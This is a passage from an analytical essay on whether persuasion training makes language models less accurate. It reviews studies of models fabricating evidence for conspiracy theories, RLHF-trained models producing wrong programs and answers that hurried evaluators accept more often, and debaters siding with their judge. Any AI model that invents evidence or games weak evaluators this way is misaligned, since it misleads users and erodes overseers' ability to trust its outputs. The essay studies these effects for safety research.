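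Some of the drop has a different cause. In 14.8% of the conversations where the accurate model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't comply and often ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model was still 64% as effective as the standard model, which could invent evidence. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction largely to the conversations in which the model didn't comply, but their figures suggest that about half of it comes from weaker persuasion in the other conversations.

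The remaining loss of about four points bears on direct selection. The model made about 12 relevant, checkable claims per conversation with or without the accuracy instruction. When it promoted a theory, the instruction cut the number of false claims from about three to fewer than one. The instruction therefore mostly replaced false claims with true ones, and it changed accuracy about ten times as much as the UK instruction to fabricate did. If this replacement explains the whole loss, each false claim was worth roughly two points more than the true claim that replaced it.

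This estimate may be too high. A model that has to be accurate may also hedge more and argue less forcefully. Costello and colleagues also recruited separate groups of participants for the second and third experiments, with average ages of 59 and 48, and the later group may have been harder to persuade. The stable effect of debunking is some evidence against both explanations, since either one should have made debunking less effective too. But hedging might weaken arguments for a conspiracy theory more than arguments against it, because an honest account of the theory needs more qualifications than an honest account of why it is wrong.

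Comparisons within each experiment also point to a smaller effect. The standard model that could invent evidence raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, almost as much as its overall average of 11.9. The model without safeguards raised it by 10.7 points in its most accurate quarter, compared with 13.6 overall. If each false claim had added two points, the most accurate conversations should have been several points less persuasive. One possible explanation is that these conversations were about theories with more true evidence in their favor, so the model needed fewer false claims to persuade.

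A model trained to persuade could also mislead with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. The model could therefore become more misleading without its claims becoming less accurate, and a fact-checker that rates one claim at a time would miss the change.

The fourth experiment gives little sign that more lying means more persuasion. It used four newer models, all with permission to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The other three usually complied:

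| Model | False claims when promoting | Promoting: change in belief | Debunking: change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 | −25.3 |

Gemini made the highest share of false claims and was the least effective at promoting the theories. It was the most effective at debunking them, so it wasn't a weak persuader in general. Some of the gap in promotion reflects the 12% of promoting conversations in which it didn't comply, compared with 3% for Claude. Three models are too few to show that false claims reduce persuasion, but the results don't fit a simple rule that each additional false claim increases it.

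The largest changes of mind were also mostly toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of participants in the debunking conversations moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the promoting ones. If invented evidence made the most persuasive conversations work, the promoting ones should have produced more of these shifts, because they had more than twice the share of false claims. This is only indirect evidence about training, which usually fixes the side a model argues for.

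### Does it matter whether the conclusion is true?

These results could be consistent if false claims help a model persuade when it has to argue for a false conclusion, but add little when both sides have plenty of true arguments. Suppose a conversation has room for 12 claims. A model can find 12 true and relevant claims for or against a higher minimum wage, so inventing another helps it little. It will struggle to find 12 to support the conclusion that the moon landings were fake, so an invented claim fills a gap or replaces a weak one.

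This fits the overall pattern. The UK experiments were about policies, and telling the model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive. The conspiracy theories were mostly false, and telling the model to be accurate made it less persuasive only when it promoted them. The prosecutors in the courtroom game had to argue for guilt in every trial from a short list of evidence, whether or not it supported a conviction.

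The evidence is stronger for one half of this explanation than for the other. Results from the accuracy instruction moderately support the idea that false claims help persuade people of false conclusions. But the accurate model kept about 64% of its persuasive power when it followed the instruction, so even in this case most of the persuasion did not depend on false claims.

The stable debunking results are weaker evidence than they seem that false claims add little to the case for a true conclusion. The standard model made few false claims when it debunked theories, so the accuracy instruction only reduced their share from 4.5% to 4.0%. The version without safeguards gives a slightly better comparison. Its debunking claims were 11.8% false, or about one more false claim per conversation than under the accuracy instruction, and its effect was 1.1 points larger, with a margin of error of about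 three points. The data are therefore consistent with a false claim adding nothing to a true case, but also with it adding two points, as it may for a false case.

Other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Belief in a conspiracy theory is a belief about facts, which invented evidence can change directly. Support for a policy depends partly on values, so a false statistic may matter less even when the true statistics are unfavorable. The results also may not conflict, because the UK instruction changed accuracy too little, relative to the comparison group, to reveal an effect of two points per false claim.

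If arguing for the truth made persuasion much easier, it would be clearer why a persuader arguing against the truth needs false claims to compensate. So far, it is not very clear that language models persuade better when they argue for the truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did significantly better when they argued for the truth, while the models' advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

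A better test would have the same model argue for true and false conclusions, and randomly allow or forbid invented evidence for each. If the explanation is right, allowing invented evidence should increase persuasiveness much more for the false conclusions. The permission would also have to change the model's claims substantially for both true and false conclusions, which hasn't happened so far.

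Researchers could test part of the explanation without recruiting anyone, by using a reward model like the one in the UK experiments. They could take a persuasive reply, replace one true figure with an equally precise false one, and have the reward model score both versions. Some of the false figures would support the argument more than the true one does, and others would support it less. If only the favorable errors raised the score, the reward model would be rewarding convenient evidence, which a language model can invent whenever it can't find any. Researchers could repeat the test on issues with strong evidence for both sides and on issues where nearly all the evidence points one way, to see where the ability to invent evidence matters most. The test would show what best-of-k selection rewards, though not how real people react.

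## How much depends on what the audience can check

The same persuasion training could lower accuracy with one audience and raise it with another, depending on how often each audience notices false claims.

Suppose a convenient false claim moves the audience g points further than the best true one if nobody notices the error, and c points less if somebody does. If the audience notices with probability d, the average advantage of the false claim is

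(1 − d) × g − d × c.

A false claim gains g points when it passes and loses c when the audience catches it, so its expected gain is positive until the fraction caught, d, reaches g / (g + c). If g is 1 and c is 4, training favors accuracy once the audience catches more than one in five false claims. In the courtroom game, d was close to zero because the juror had instructions to believe the evidence.

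However, d can change during training. Audiences catch some kinds of error more easily than others, and training discourages only the kinds they catch. The errors that remain are harder to notice, so an audience that catches half of an untrained model's errors may catch far less than half of the trained model's.

### Single advisers and debaters

The clearest demonstration that the audience's access to evidence matters comes from an experiment with best-of-k selection. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and each had one right answer and one plausible wrong one.

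In one version, called consultancy, a single model argued for an answer it was assigned, which was wrong half the time. The judge could ask it questions. In the other version, debate, two copies of the same model argued for opposite answers. Each version lasted three rounds and had a total limit of 900 words. The models could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

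To make the models more persuasive, the researchers generated k versions of each argument and kept the one that GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, rated most convincing without access to the story. They tried values of k from 1 (no selection) to 32 and saw little gain beyond 16. The accuracy of a GPT-4-Turbo judge fell as selection made single advisers more persuasive, but rose as it made debaters more persuasive. The table gives the judges' accuracy at k = 16.

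| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, so the single adviser barely helped the language model. People did much better, but the evidence about how selection affects them is weaker. Khan and colleagues did not vary k alone for human judges. They found that people judged debates between two weaker debaters less accurately, but those debaters used different underlying models.

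The judge's accuracy differs from claim accuracy. Because the researchers assigned the sides, selection could not change how often a model argued for the wrong answer, only how much more persuasive the right answer was than the wrong one. An accuracy of 54% means that the judge accepted an adviser's answer 8 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In debate, the gap was more than 50 points. A model that could choose its own side would have a strong incentive to argue for the truth in a debate, but very little incentive as a single adviser to this judge. With human judges, the incentive would be strong in both cases, because the gap was 56 points even with a single adviser.

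### Why an opponent reverses the effect

Suppose a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time, and judges accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The judges are then correct 75% of the time. If selection raises these rates to 95% and 65%, their accuracy falls to 65%, because advisers with wrong answers had more room to improve. Khan and colleagues suggest that something like this happened. Post-training had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones. Models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and selection would discard those replies.

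In a debate, the side with the right answer can also improve by pointing out what the other side left out. The researchers read every transcript in which a human judge had chosen wrongly. With single advisers, the main problem, in 74% of these cases, was that the judge could not get the adviser to reveal the passages that contradicted it. In debates, the main problem, in 67% of cases, was that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Selecting for persuasion worsens the problem with single advisers, because a more persuasive adviser is better at avoiding such passages. But it reduces the problem in debates, because more persuasive debaters choose better quotations.

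This depends on both sides being about equally good. Khan and colleagues measured accuracy in debates between copies of the same model with the same amount of selection. If only the side arguing for the wrong answer had gone through selection, the judge could easily have done worse than without any selection.

Later experiments support the result for debate more clearly than the result for single advisers. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger, though the improvement was smaller. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a model to win debates rather than relying on selection, and found that judges became more accurate as the model got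 better at debating. They found no such relationship for models trained to persuade as single advisers.

### Evidence that the judge can verify

Khan and colleagues also varied what the judge could check. When the models could argue but not quote, judges were less accurate in both debate and consultancy. They were most accurate when the models could only quote. The side with the right answer therefore benefited from verified quotations and was hurt by free argument.

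Giving the judge a way to check quotations helped only if the judge used it. With the researchers' early instructions, a language model judge was about equally accurate whether the program had marked a debater's quotations as verified or unverified. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress the difference, changing the labels had a large effect. A reward based on the judge with the early instructions would hardly have penalized invented quotations, even though each was marked as unverified.

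The researchers do not expect debate to work as well without verified evidence. A debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who had not read the real one would have to choose between two accounts. In earlier tests on general-knowledge and reasoning questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate mostly did worse than letting the model answer alone.

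Even when the judge can verify every fact, a debate may be too short to reveal the truth. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey analysed this problem in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). In their simplest model, the answer to a question depends on facts about the world. The debaters take turns revealing these facts, which they cannot falsify, and the judge then picks the answer that seems closer to the truth.

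If the answer depends on ten facts and each debater can reveal ten, the debater defending the true answer wins, because they can reveal all ten alone. If each can reveal fewer, that debater is not guaranteed to win. Suppose the question is whether an even or odd number of ten switches are on. A judge who has seen nine of them still knows nothing about the answer. For other questions, each new fact can reverse the judge's opinion, so the outcome depends on who speaks last.

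Kovařík and Carey propose judging a debate format by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. The standard also makes sense for persuasion training, because strong optimization ends up near the most persuasive answer. Many political questions are difficult by this standard. Whether a minimum wage should rise depends on far more facts than fit into a nine-minute conversation, so even a persuader that states only verified facts can choose the ones that favor its side.

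### Training on the approval of hurried evaluators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments, has a similar weakness if those people have too little time to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions from QuALITY and programming problems. The reward was predicted human approval instead of belief shift, but a model scores well on either by convincing someone.

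For the questions, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose an answer and argue for it. They used two reward models in separate runs. One predicted whether a person would accept an answer and its argument, based on the verdicts of the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study, who had not read the stories. The other had learned from users' general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because their evaluators usually relied on two or three simple tests. This rule predicted the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as one evaluator's verdicts predicted another's.

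New evaluators then judged output from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged answers could consult the passage but had only three minutes, and the average passage takes about 15 minutes to read. The 10 who judged programs were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
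|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, predicted verdict | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers and programs were hardly more often correct than before, so the extra approval must have gone mostly to wrong ones. In programming, approval and the error rate both rose by about 14 points. Accepting more correct programs would have lowered the error rate, so nearly all the additional approvals were mistakes. With the reward for predicted verdicts, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers in every 100 and about five fewer right ones, and more than half of their verdicts were wrong.

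The last column of the table shows that d fell during training. In programming, for example, evaluators rejected 70% of wrong programs before training and only 52% afterwards. Many of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, although training had used different tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but only the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions (short, separately named pieces of code). Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the result.

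### A better reward on the same tasks

A control experiment suggests that the reward caused most of this. Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose much less, a difference that drift alone would not explain.

The control is more informative for programming than for question answering. The question-answering control model earned reward only for its answers, so its training did not encourage better arguments. Its arguments were often unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure, which counted as not accepting the answer. Part of the difference therefore comes from comparing a model trained to argue with one that was not. In programming there was no separate argument to improve, and the better reward left evaluators more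 confident and better calibrated.

Another weakness in the results for the questions is that the model may not have seen the full passages. The paper's summary of its training data lists only the question and the possible answers as the model's input. The average passage has about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than the 4,096 that the model, Llama 2, can process at once. Some of the published arguments quote real fragments, so the model may have seen part of the text. But if it usually lacked the evidence, it had little chance of becoming more accurate, and inventing support was the main way left to improve. We would then learn less from the experiment about ordinary RLHF and more about models that have to argue without evidence, like the prosecutors in the courtroom game.

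The programming result does not have this problem, since each problem description contained everything the model needed. It is good evidence that a reward based on weak checks can make errors harder to find. But the researchers used a small model and wrote the reward rule themselves to imitate hurried evaluators, so the result doesn't show how large the effect is in commercial training.

### Whether true positions are easier to argue for

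If people found true positions more convincing even without checking them, training language models to persuade would lower their accuracy less. Two recent experiments compared how often people accept true and false answers, and tested whether the difference is as large for language models as for human persuaders.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz of trivia, optical illusions and forecasts. Each quiz taker chatted with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for steering them to a particular answer. That answer was right for some questions and wrong for others. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them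 with an adviser. The table uses results from that paper's fourth experiment, in which the adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. On the last question, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer.

| Experiment and persuader | Accepted when true | Accepted when false | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Salvi and colleagues, Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% | 43 |
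| Liu, Salvi and colleagues, people | 85.1% | 35.4% | 50 |
| *Do People Trust AI Assistants*, GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 |
| *Do People Trust AI Assistants*, people | 65% | 33% | 32 |

The gaps in the quiz are larger partly because many quiz takers already knew the right answer. That should be about equally true whoever the persuader was, so the comparison between Claude and people is still useful. Both experiments found a smaller gap for the language model than for people. But in the second experiment, the difference between 15 and 32 points could be due to chance (p = 0.271), and in the quiz, Claude had less room to improve on true answers than on false ones. The evidence that truth helps language models less than it helps people is therefore suggestive at best.

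One would expect a smaller gap from a persuader that can argue fluently for either side. In the GPT-5 experiment, human advisers often lacked the knowledge to defend their assigned answer. They made false statements in 35% of conversations when arguing for the correct answer, while GPT-5 did so in about 5%. Both made false statements in most conversations when defending a false answer.

How much the truth helps also depends on what the listener already knows. Across all four experiments in the 2026 paper, a language model that disagreed with a participant was about 17 points more successful with a true answer than with a false one when the participant had been 90% confident, but only about 1 point more successful when the participant had been 50% confident. Nearly all of the difference came from participants who were right and confident, who were hard to talk out of their answer.

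This makes belief shift an awkward training signal. People who are unsure shift their beliefs the most, so they provide much of the reward, but they are also the least able to tell a true argument from a false one. People who could penalize an error tend not to shift their beliefs much.

Conversation itself may help people notice errors. In the third experiment, among participants who never learned the right answers, the model persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. When it stated its answer without giving reasons, the figures were 25% and 32%. People seem to have noticed that the arguments for wrong answers were weaker. However, this comparison was exploratory, and the model sometimes gave up a false position, which made the truth look more persuasive by comparison.

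### Arguing against a model's own beliefs

On many political and moral questions no answer is simply true, but a model may still give one answer consistently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, treated such consistent answers as the model's beliefs. They asked four models about 300 dilemmas and contested questions, five times each, and kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models then argued for and against their usual answers before another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

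The models were more persuasive when they defended their usual answers, both in debates and as single advisers. This might mean that insincere arguments are harder to make well, in which case persuasion training would tend to favor sincerity. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments directly, it rated arguments against a model's usual answer as better, especially in clarity and relevance. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' opinions, since developers train these models on similar text and in similar ways. A judge that already agrees with a position will find it more convincing, whether or not the debater believes it.

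Carro and colleagues also described to the models a judge who would probably disagree with their usual answer, then let them choose a side. The models tended to choose the judge's side. A persuader that can pick its position may therefore do better by agreeing with its audience than by defending what it would otherwise say. A reward based on the judge's final choice would reinforce that tendency. A reward based on how far the judge's belief shifts would reinforce it less, because a judge who already agrees has little room to move.

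### The objection that people are not gullible

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most writers on propaganda assume. They compare new claims with what they already know, consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and usually reject what doesn't fit. If so, a model that invents evidence should lose credibility, and persuasion training should teach it to stop.

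But people who are hard to persuade can't necessarily tell truth from falsehood. If they discount everything a stranger tells them by half, true and false claims both earn half as much reward, and whichever kind earned more before still does. By the covariance result, general scepticism therefore slows training down without making it favor the truth. Training favors the truth only if the audience discounts false claims more than true ones, which people can do only when they have something to compare the claims with.

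People learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out it was wrong. In the first experiment of the 2026 paper, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. An assistant that had been right four times in a row persuaded 95% of them on the next question, while one that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, participants did not see the correct answers, and four wrong answers in a row made no measurable difference (90% after four right answers, 89% after four wrong ones).

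Political conversations are closer to the second case. The paper notes that feedback may never come on political matters, because nothing decisively settles them. People can often look up individual claims easily, such as a figure for hospital waiting times, but they rarely do so during a conversation. In the UK experiments, participants gave their final rating right after the conversation, so nothing they looked up later could affect the score that trained the reward model.

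In real politics, opponents and journalists correct false claims, and a campaign that relies on invented figures may eventually suffer for it. But the correction may reach different people or come weeks later, while training uses a score from the end of the conversation. Developers could make the reward reflect some of these corrections by measuring belief shift a few days later, or after an equally capable model has replied. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that the reply would help most if the audience could verify the evidence on both sides.

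## Errors that come with a larger number of claims

Indirect selection requires a rewarded feature that brings errors with it, and the best candidate is claim density. The argument has three steps. Conversations with more fact-checkable claims are more persuasive. Training for persuasion therefore makes a model produce more claims. The additional claims are less accurate than the ones it would have made anyway. The first step has the most evidence.

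### Do more claims persuade more?

In the UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average number of claims under each of the eight persuasion strategies with the average attitude afterwards. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The "information prompt", an instruction to present facts and evidence, produced the most claims and was the most persuasive. It moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

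In a second analysis, the typical number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across every combination of model, prompt, personalization and training method. Among models that their developers had post-trained, it explained 75%.

Neither figure shows that the claims themselves caused the persuasion, because the conditions also differ in other ways. In the third study, the strategy of telling people that others like them supported the policy raised the number of claims from 4.3 under the basic instruction to 12.0. At 0.30 points per claim, this should have added about 2.3 points of persuasion, but the effect was 0.9 points smaller, so the content of the claims evidently matters too.

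Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, changed the amount of information more directly. They gave newer commercial models the information prompt and limited some of them to the speed and message length of elite human debaters. The limited models wrote about 55 words per message instead of 294 and took about 92 seconds to reply instead of less than one. Claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and of the arguments' strength fell by about 12 points out of 100, nearly twice the drop in their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood.

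The limit changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so having fewer claims may not explain the whole loss. If it does, each of the 25 missing claims would have added about 0.17 points, little more than half the earlier estimate. Later claims probably add less than earlier ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, persuasion closely followed the logarithm of the number of claims (R² = 0.89). On such a curve, going from 5 claims to 10 helps as much as going from 20 to 40, and each further claim still adds something.

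Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that facts help a model persuade, but they provide less evidence about whether the number of facts matters. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. When they told it to persuade without facts or reasoning, it made 7.1 claims per conversation instead of 26.2 and was substantially less effective. When they told it to keep its replies as short as possible, the replies were about half as long but not clearly less effective. The shorter replies may have kept the most useful claims. The experiment may also have missed a moderate loss of effect, because only 137 people received the short replies and Costello and colleagues had chosen group sizes to detect a halving of the effect.

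For this kind of selection to lower accuracy, false claims must also persuade nearly as well as true ones. In the experiment with debaters, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). Participants could barely tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. These are correlations, though, and in the third of the earlier UK studies, inaccurate claims were associated with almost no additional persuasion. The evidence is mixed, but it leans towards audiences rewarding claims whether or not they are true.

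### Does optimizing for persuasion add claims?

In the UK experiments, the reward model added 1.15 claims to the Llama models' conversations and raised their persuasive effect by 2.32 points. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. Even on the logarithmic curve, where the first few claims count for more, they would explain about a third. The reward model must mostly have picked replies for other reasons, perhaps their more relevant arguments or more confident tone.

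The additional claims could still account for the whole loss of accuracy. Suppose the Llama models originally made five claims per conversation, of which 75% were accurate, and that these claims did not change. If about 63% of the additional claims were accurate, overall accuracy would fall by the measured 2.22 percentage points. Claim density might therefore explain most of the reward model's effect on accuracy but little of its effect on persuasion.

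Choosing among prompts adds far more claims than choosing among replies to the same prompt. A campaign that tried all eight strategies and kept the most persuasive would end up with the information prompt. In the third study, models made 21.8 claims per conversation with this prompt and 4.3 with the basic one. Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect, because it can change a model's whole approach to a conversation, but the UK researchers did not test it.

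### How accurate are the additional claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of using every method of increasing persuasion at once. They trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, to predict how persuasive each combination of model, prompt, personalization and training method would be. They then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, each made by a forest that had not been trained on that conversation. These conversations moved attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4.

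The table gives the number of claims and the share that were inaccurate. Multiplying the two gives the approximate number of false claims.

| Conversations | Claims | Share inaccurate | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.6 | 16.0% | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Maximal persuasion | 22.5 | 30.0% | 6.8 | 15.8 |
| Difference | 16.9 | 35% | 5.9 | 11.0 |

The share of false claims nearly doubles, but their number rises more than sevenfold. If the share had stayed at 16%, the larger number of claims would have raised the number of false ones from 0.9 to 3.6. Lower accuracy accounts for the other 3.2 false claims. People in the most persuasive conversations also read more than three times as many true claims.

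By this calculation, the additional 16.9 claims were about 65% accurate, compared with 84% for the first 5.6. (Using the 19% error rate for all claims in the UK experiments instead of 16% gives 66%.) But this assumes that the most persuasive conversations contained the same mix of claims as an average one, plus additional claims. They probably came from different models and prompts, so their first few claims may have been no more accurate than their last. The figures in the table would be the same if accuracy in these conversations was 70% from start to finish. In that case, the most persuasive models and prompts would have been less accurate throughout, and making more claims would not in itself have lowered accuracy.

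Comparing prompts within one model removes part of this problem. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With the other strategies, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. If the counts were exactly 25 and 10, the model would have made about 15.5 true claims with the information prompt and 7.8 without it, so only about half of the 15 additional claims would have been true. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the information prompt produced a smaller increase in claims and a smaller fall in accuracy, as expected if accuracy falls when the number of claims rises.

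More claims don't always mean lower accuracy, though, as the Llama models that imitated persuasive dialogues show. A higher density of claims seems to cause errors when the claims go beyond what the model has reliably learned.

### Do models run out of reliable facts?

AISI suggests that as models make more claims, they may run out of reliable facts and use less reliable information. A model arguing for shorter hospital waiting lists might first cite well-known national figures, then regional ones, and finally studies it can recall only in part.

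Theory gives a reason to expect errors in the last group. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, analyze facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In a simplified setting, they prove that a pre-trained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the fraction that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which appear many times. Later training can reduce these errors, for example by teaching a model to say it doesn't know, but training to persuade gives it little incentive to do so.

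The information prompt may lead models to use little-known facts even before they run out of familiar ones. Its full text includes instructions to focus on "NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of" and to cite specific studies. A model that follows these instructions might choose a little-known finding for its first claim. Accuracy would then fall because the facts are more obscure, even if the number of claims stayed the same.

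Differences between models also suggest that the supply of facts is only part of the explanation. In the second UK study, GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more than 30% of the time. GPT-3.5, released over two years earlier, had an error rate about 13 percentage points lower, even though GPT-4.5 almost certainly had more factual knowledge. Accuracy seems to depend on how far a model's claims go beyond its knowledge, and post-training can change that without removing any knowledge.

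The UK researchers already have an accuracy score for every claim, so the simplest test would be to check whether claims become less accurate as a conversation goes on. If models run out of facts, the first few claims should be about as accurate in long lists as in short ones, and later claims should be less accurate. But participants' questions also affect the later claims, and a sceptical participant may lead a model to less familiar topics.

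A new experiment could avoid this by randomly assigning a model to make 5, 10, 20 or 40 claims about the same policy in a single message. Researchers would then compare the accuracy of the first five claims across the four groups. If it were the same, the errors would come from running out of facts. If it were already lower in the group with 40, the larger quota must have lowered the model's standard for including a claim. A second version could give half of the models 40 verified facts. If the errors come from running out, accuracy should then hardly fall as the number of claims rises, although a model could still distort the facts it received.

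A more recent study, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), suggests that any limit has moved. The researchers gave the same information prompt to GPT-5.6-terra, a newer OpenAI model, and had it talk to 1,500 UK adults about 60 of the policies from the UK experiments. It made about 8.5 claims per conversation, more than the earlier average of 5.6, and 95.7% of them were accurate under the same fact-checking procedure. Among participants who received no disclosure about the chatbot, attitudes moved by 12.6 points. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier averages, because the researchers had chosen policies on which people were easy to persuade, but the model was clearly persuasive without making many false claims.

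The result doesn't refute the idea that models run out of facts. GPT-5.6-terra made only about a third as many claims as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o did with the same prompt, so it may have stopped well before it ran out of facts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also used only one prompt, so they could not measure whether asking for facts lowered the model's accuracy. The quota experiment would show what happens when this model has to make at least 25 claims.

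### Losses of accuracy without persuasion training

Several of the largest losses of accuracy in the UK experiments did not come from persuasion training. The information prompt lowered the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o by 16 percentage points without changing the model. With the same prompt, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in the second study and from 82% to 72% in the third. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by only 2.22 points. Since a one-paragraph instruction reduced accuracy several times as much as optimization did, the Goodhart explanation may not identify the real cause.

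One reply is that the prompt triggers the same feature that training would reward, a large number of specific claims. Indirect selection requires that making many such claims leads to errors, whatever the reason for making them. The researchers tested this directly by assigning the information prompt at random, and accuracy fell as predicted. A model that learned through training to make as many claims might well become less accurate too.

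Researchers can also select prompts for persuasiveness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* use the information prompt because it was the most persuasive of eight in the earlier experiments. Choosing a prompt this way is a form of optimization, even though it involves no training. It can lower accuracy more than choosing among replies to a single prompt, because prompts vary more than those replies do.

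This reply is limited, because someone who asked for 25 little-known facts out of curiosity would probably get many of the same errors. Some models state things they don't know when a task calls for more information. Persuasion training doesn't create that weakness, though it may exploit it and make it worse. The effect of the prompt also doesn't support direct selection, because asking for evidence doesn't reward falsehood.

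The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is harder to explain. Averaged over conditions, the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's general post-training, whose details are not public. They would expect a smaller gain in persuasion, 3.19 points, from training a model with 100 times as much computing power.

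The information prompt can explain only part of this loss. About one conversation in eight used it, so the newer version's overall accuracy must have been roughly 76%, and the older version's about 88%. Even with the other strategies, where it made fewer than 10 claims per conversation, the newer version was only 78% accurate. So most of the loss occurred in conversations of moderate length. Either the newer version ran out of facts very early, or training had made it more likely to state things it was unsure of.

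General training may have worked partly like persuasion training. Developers commonly reward replies that people prefer, and people may prefer detailed, confident replies for some of the same reasons they find them persuasive. This is plausible because, in Wen and colleagues' experiments, training for approval led evaluators to accept more wrong answers. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the reward for approval changed between the two versions. If we took every unexplained loss of accuracy as evidence of hidden persuasion training, no result could count against the Goodhart explanation.

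A different reward with the same omission could also have caused the loss. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise an unsure model's score but not lower it. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. It still scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

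A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and no answer earns 0, a model with probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × L

from answering. This is positive only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is more than 75% sure.

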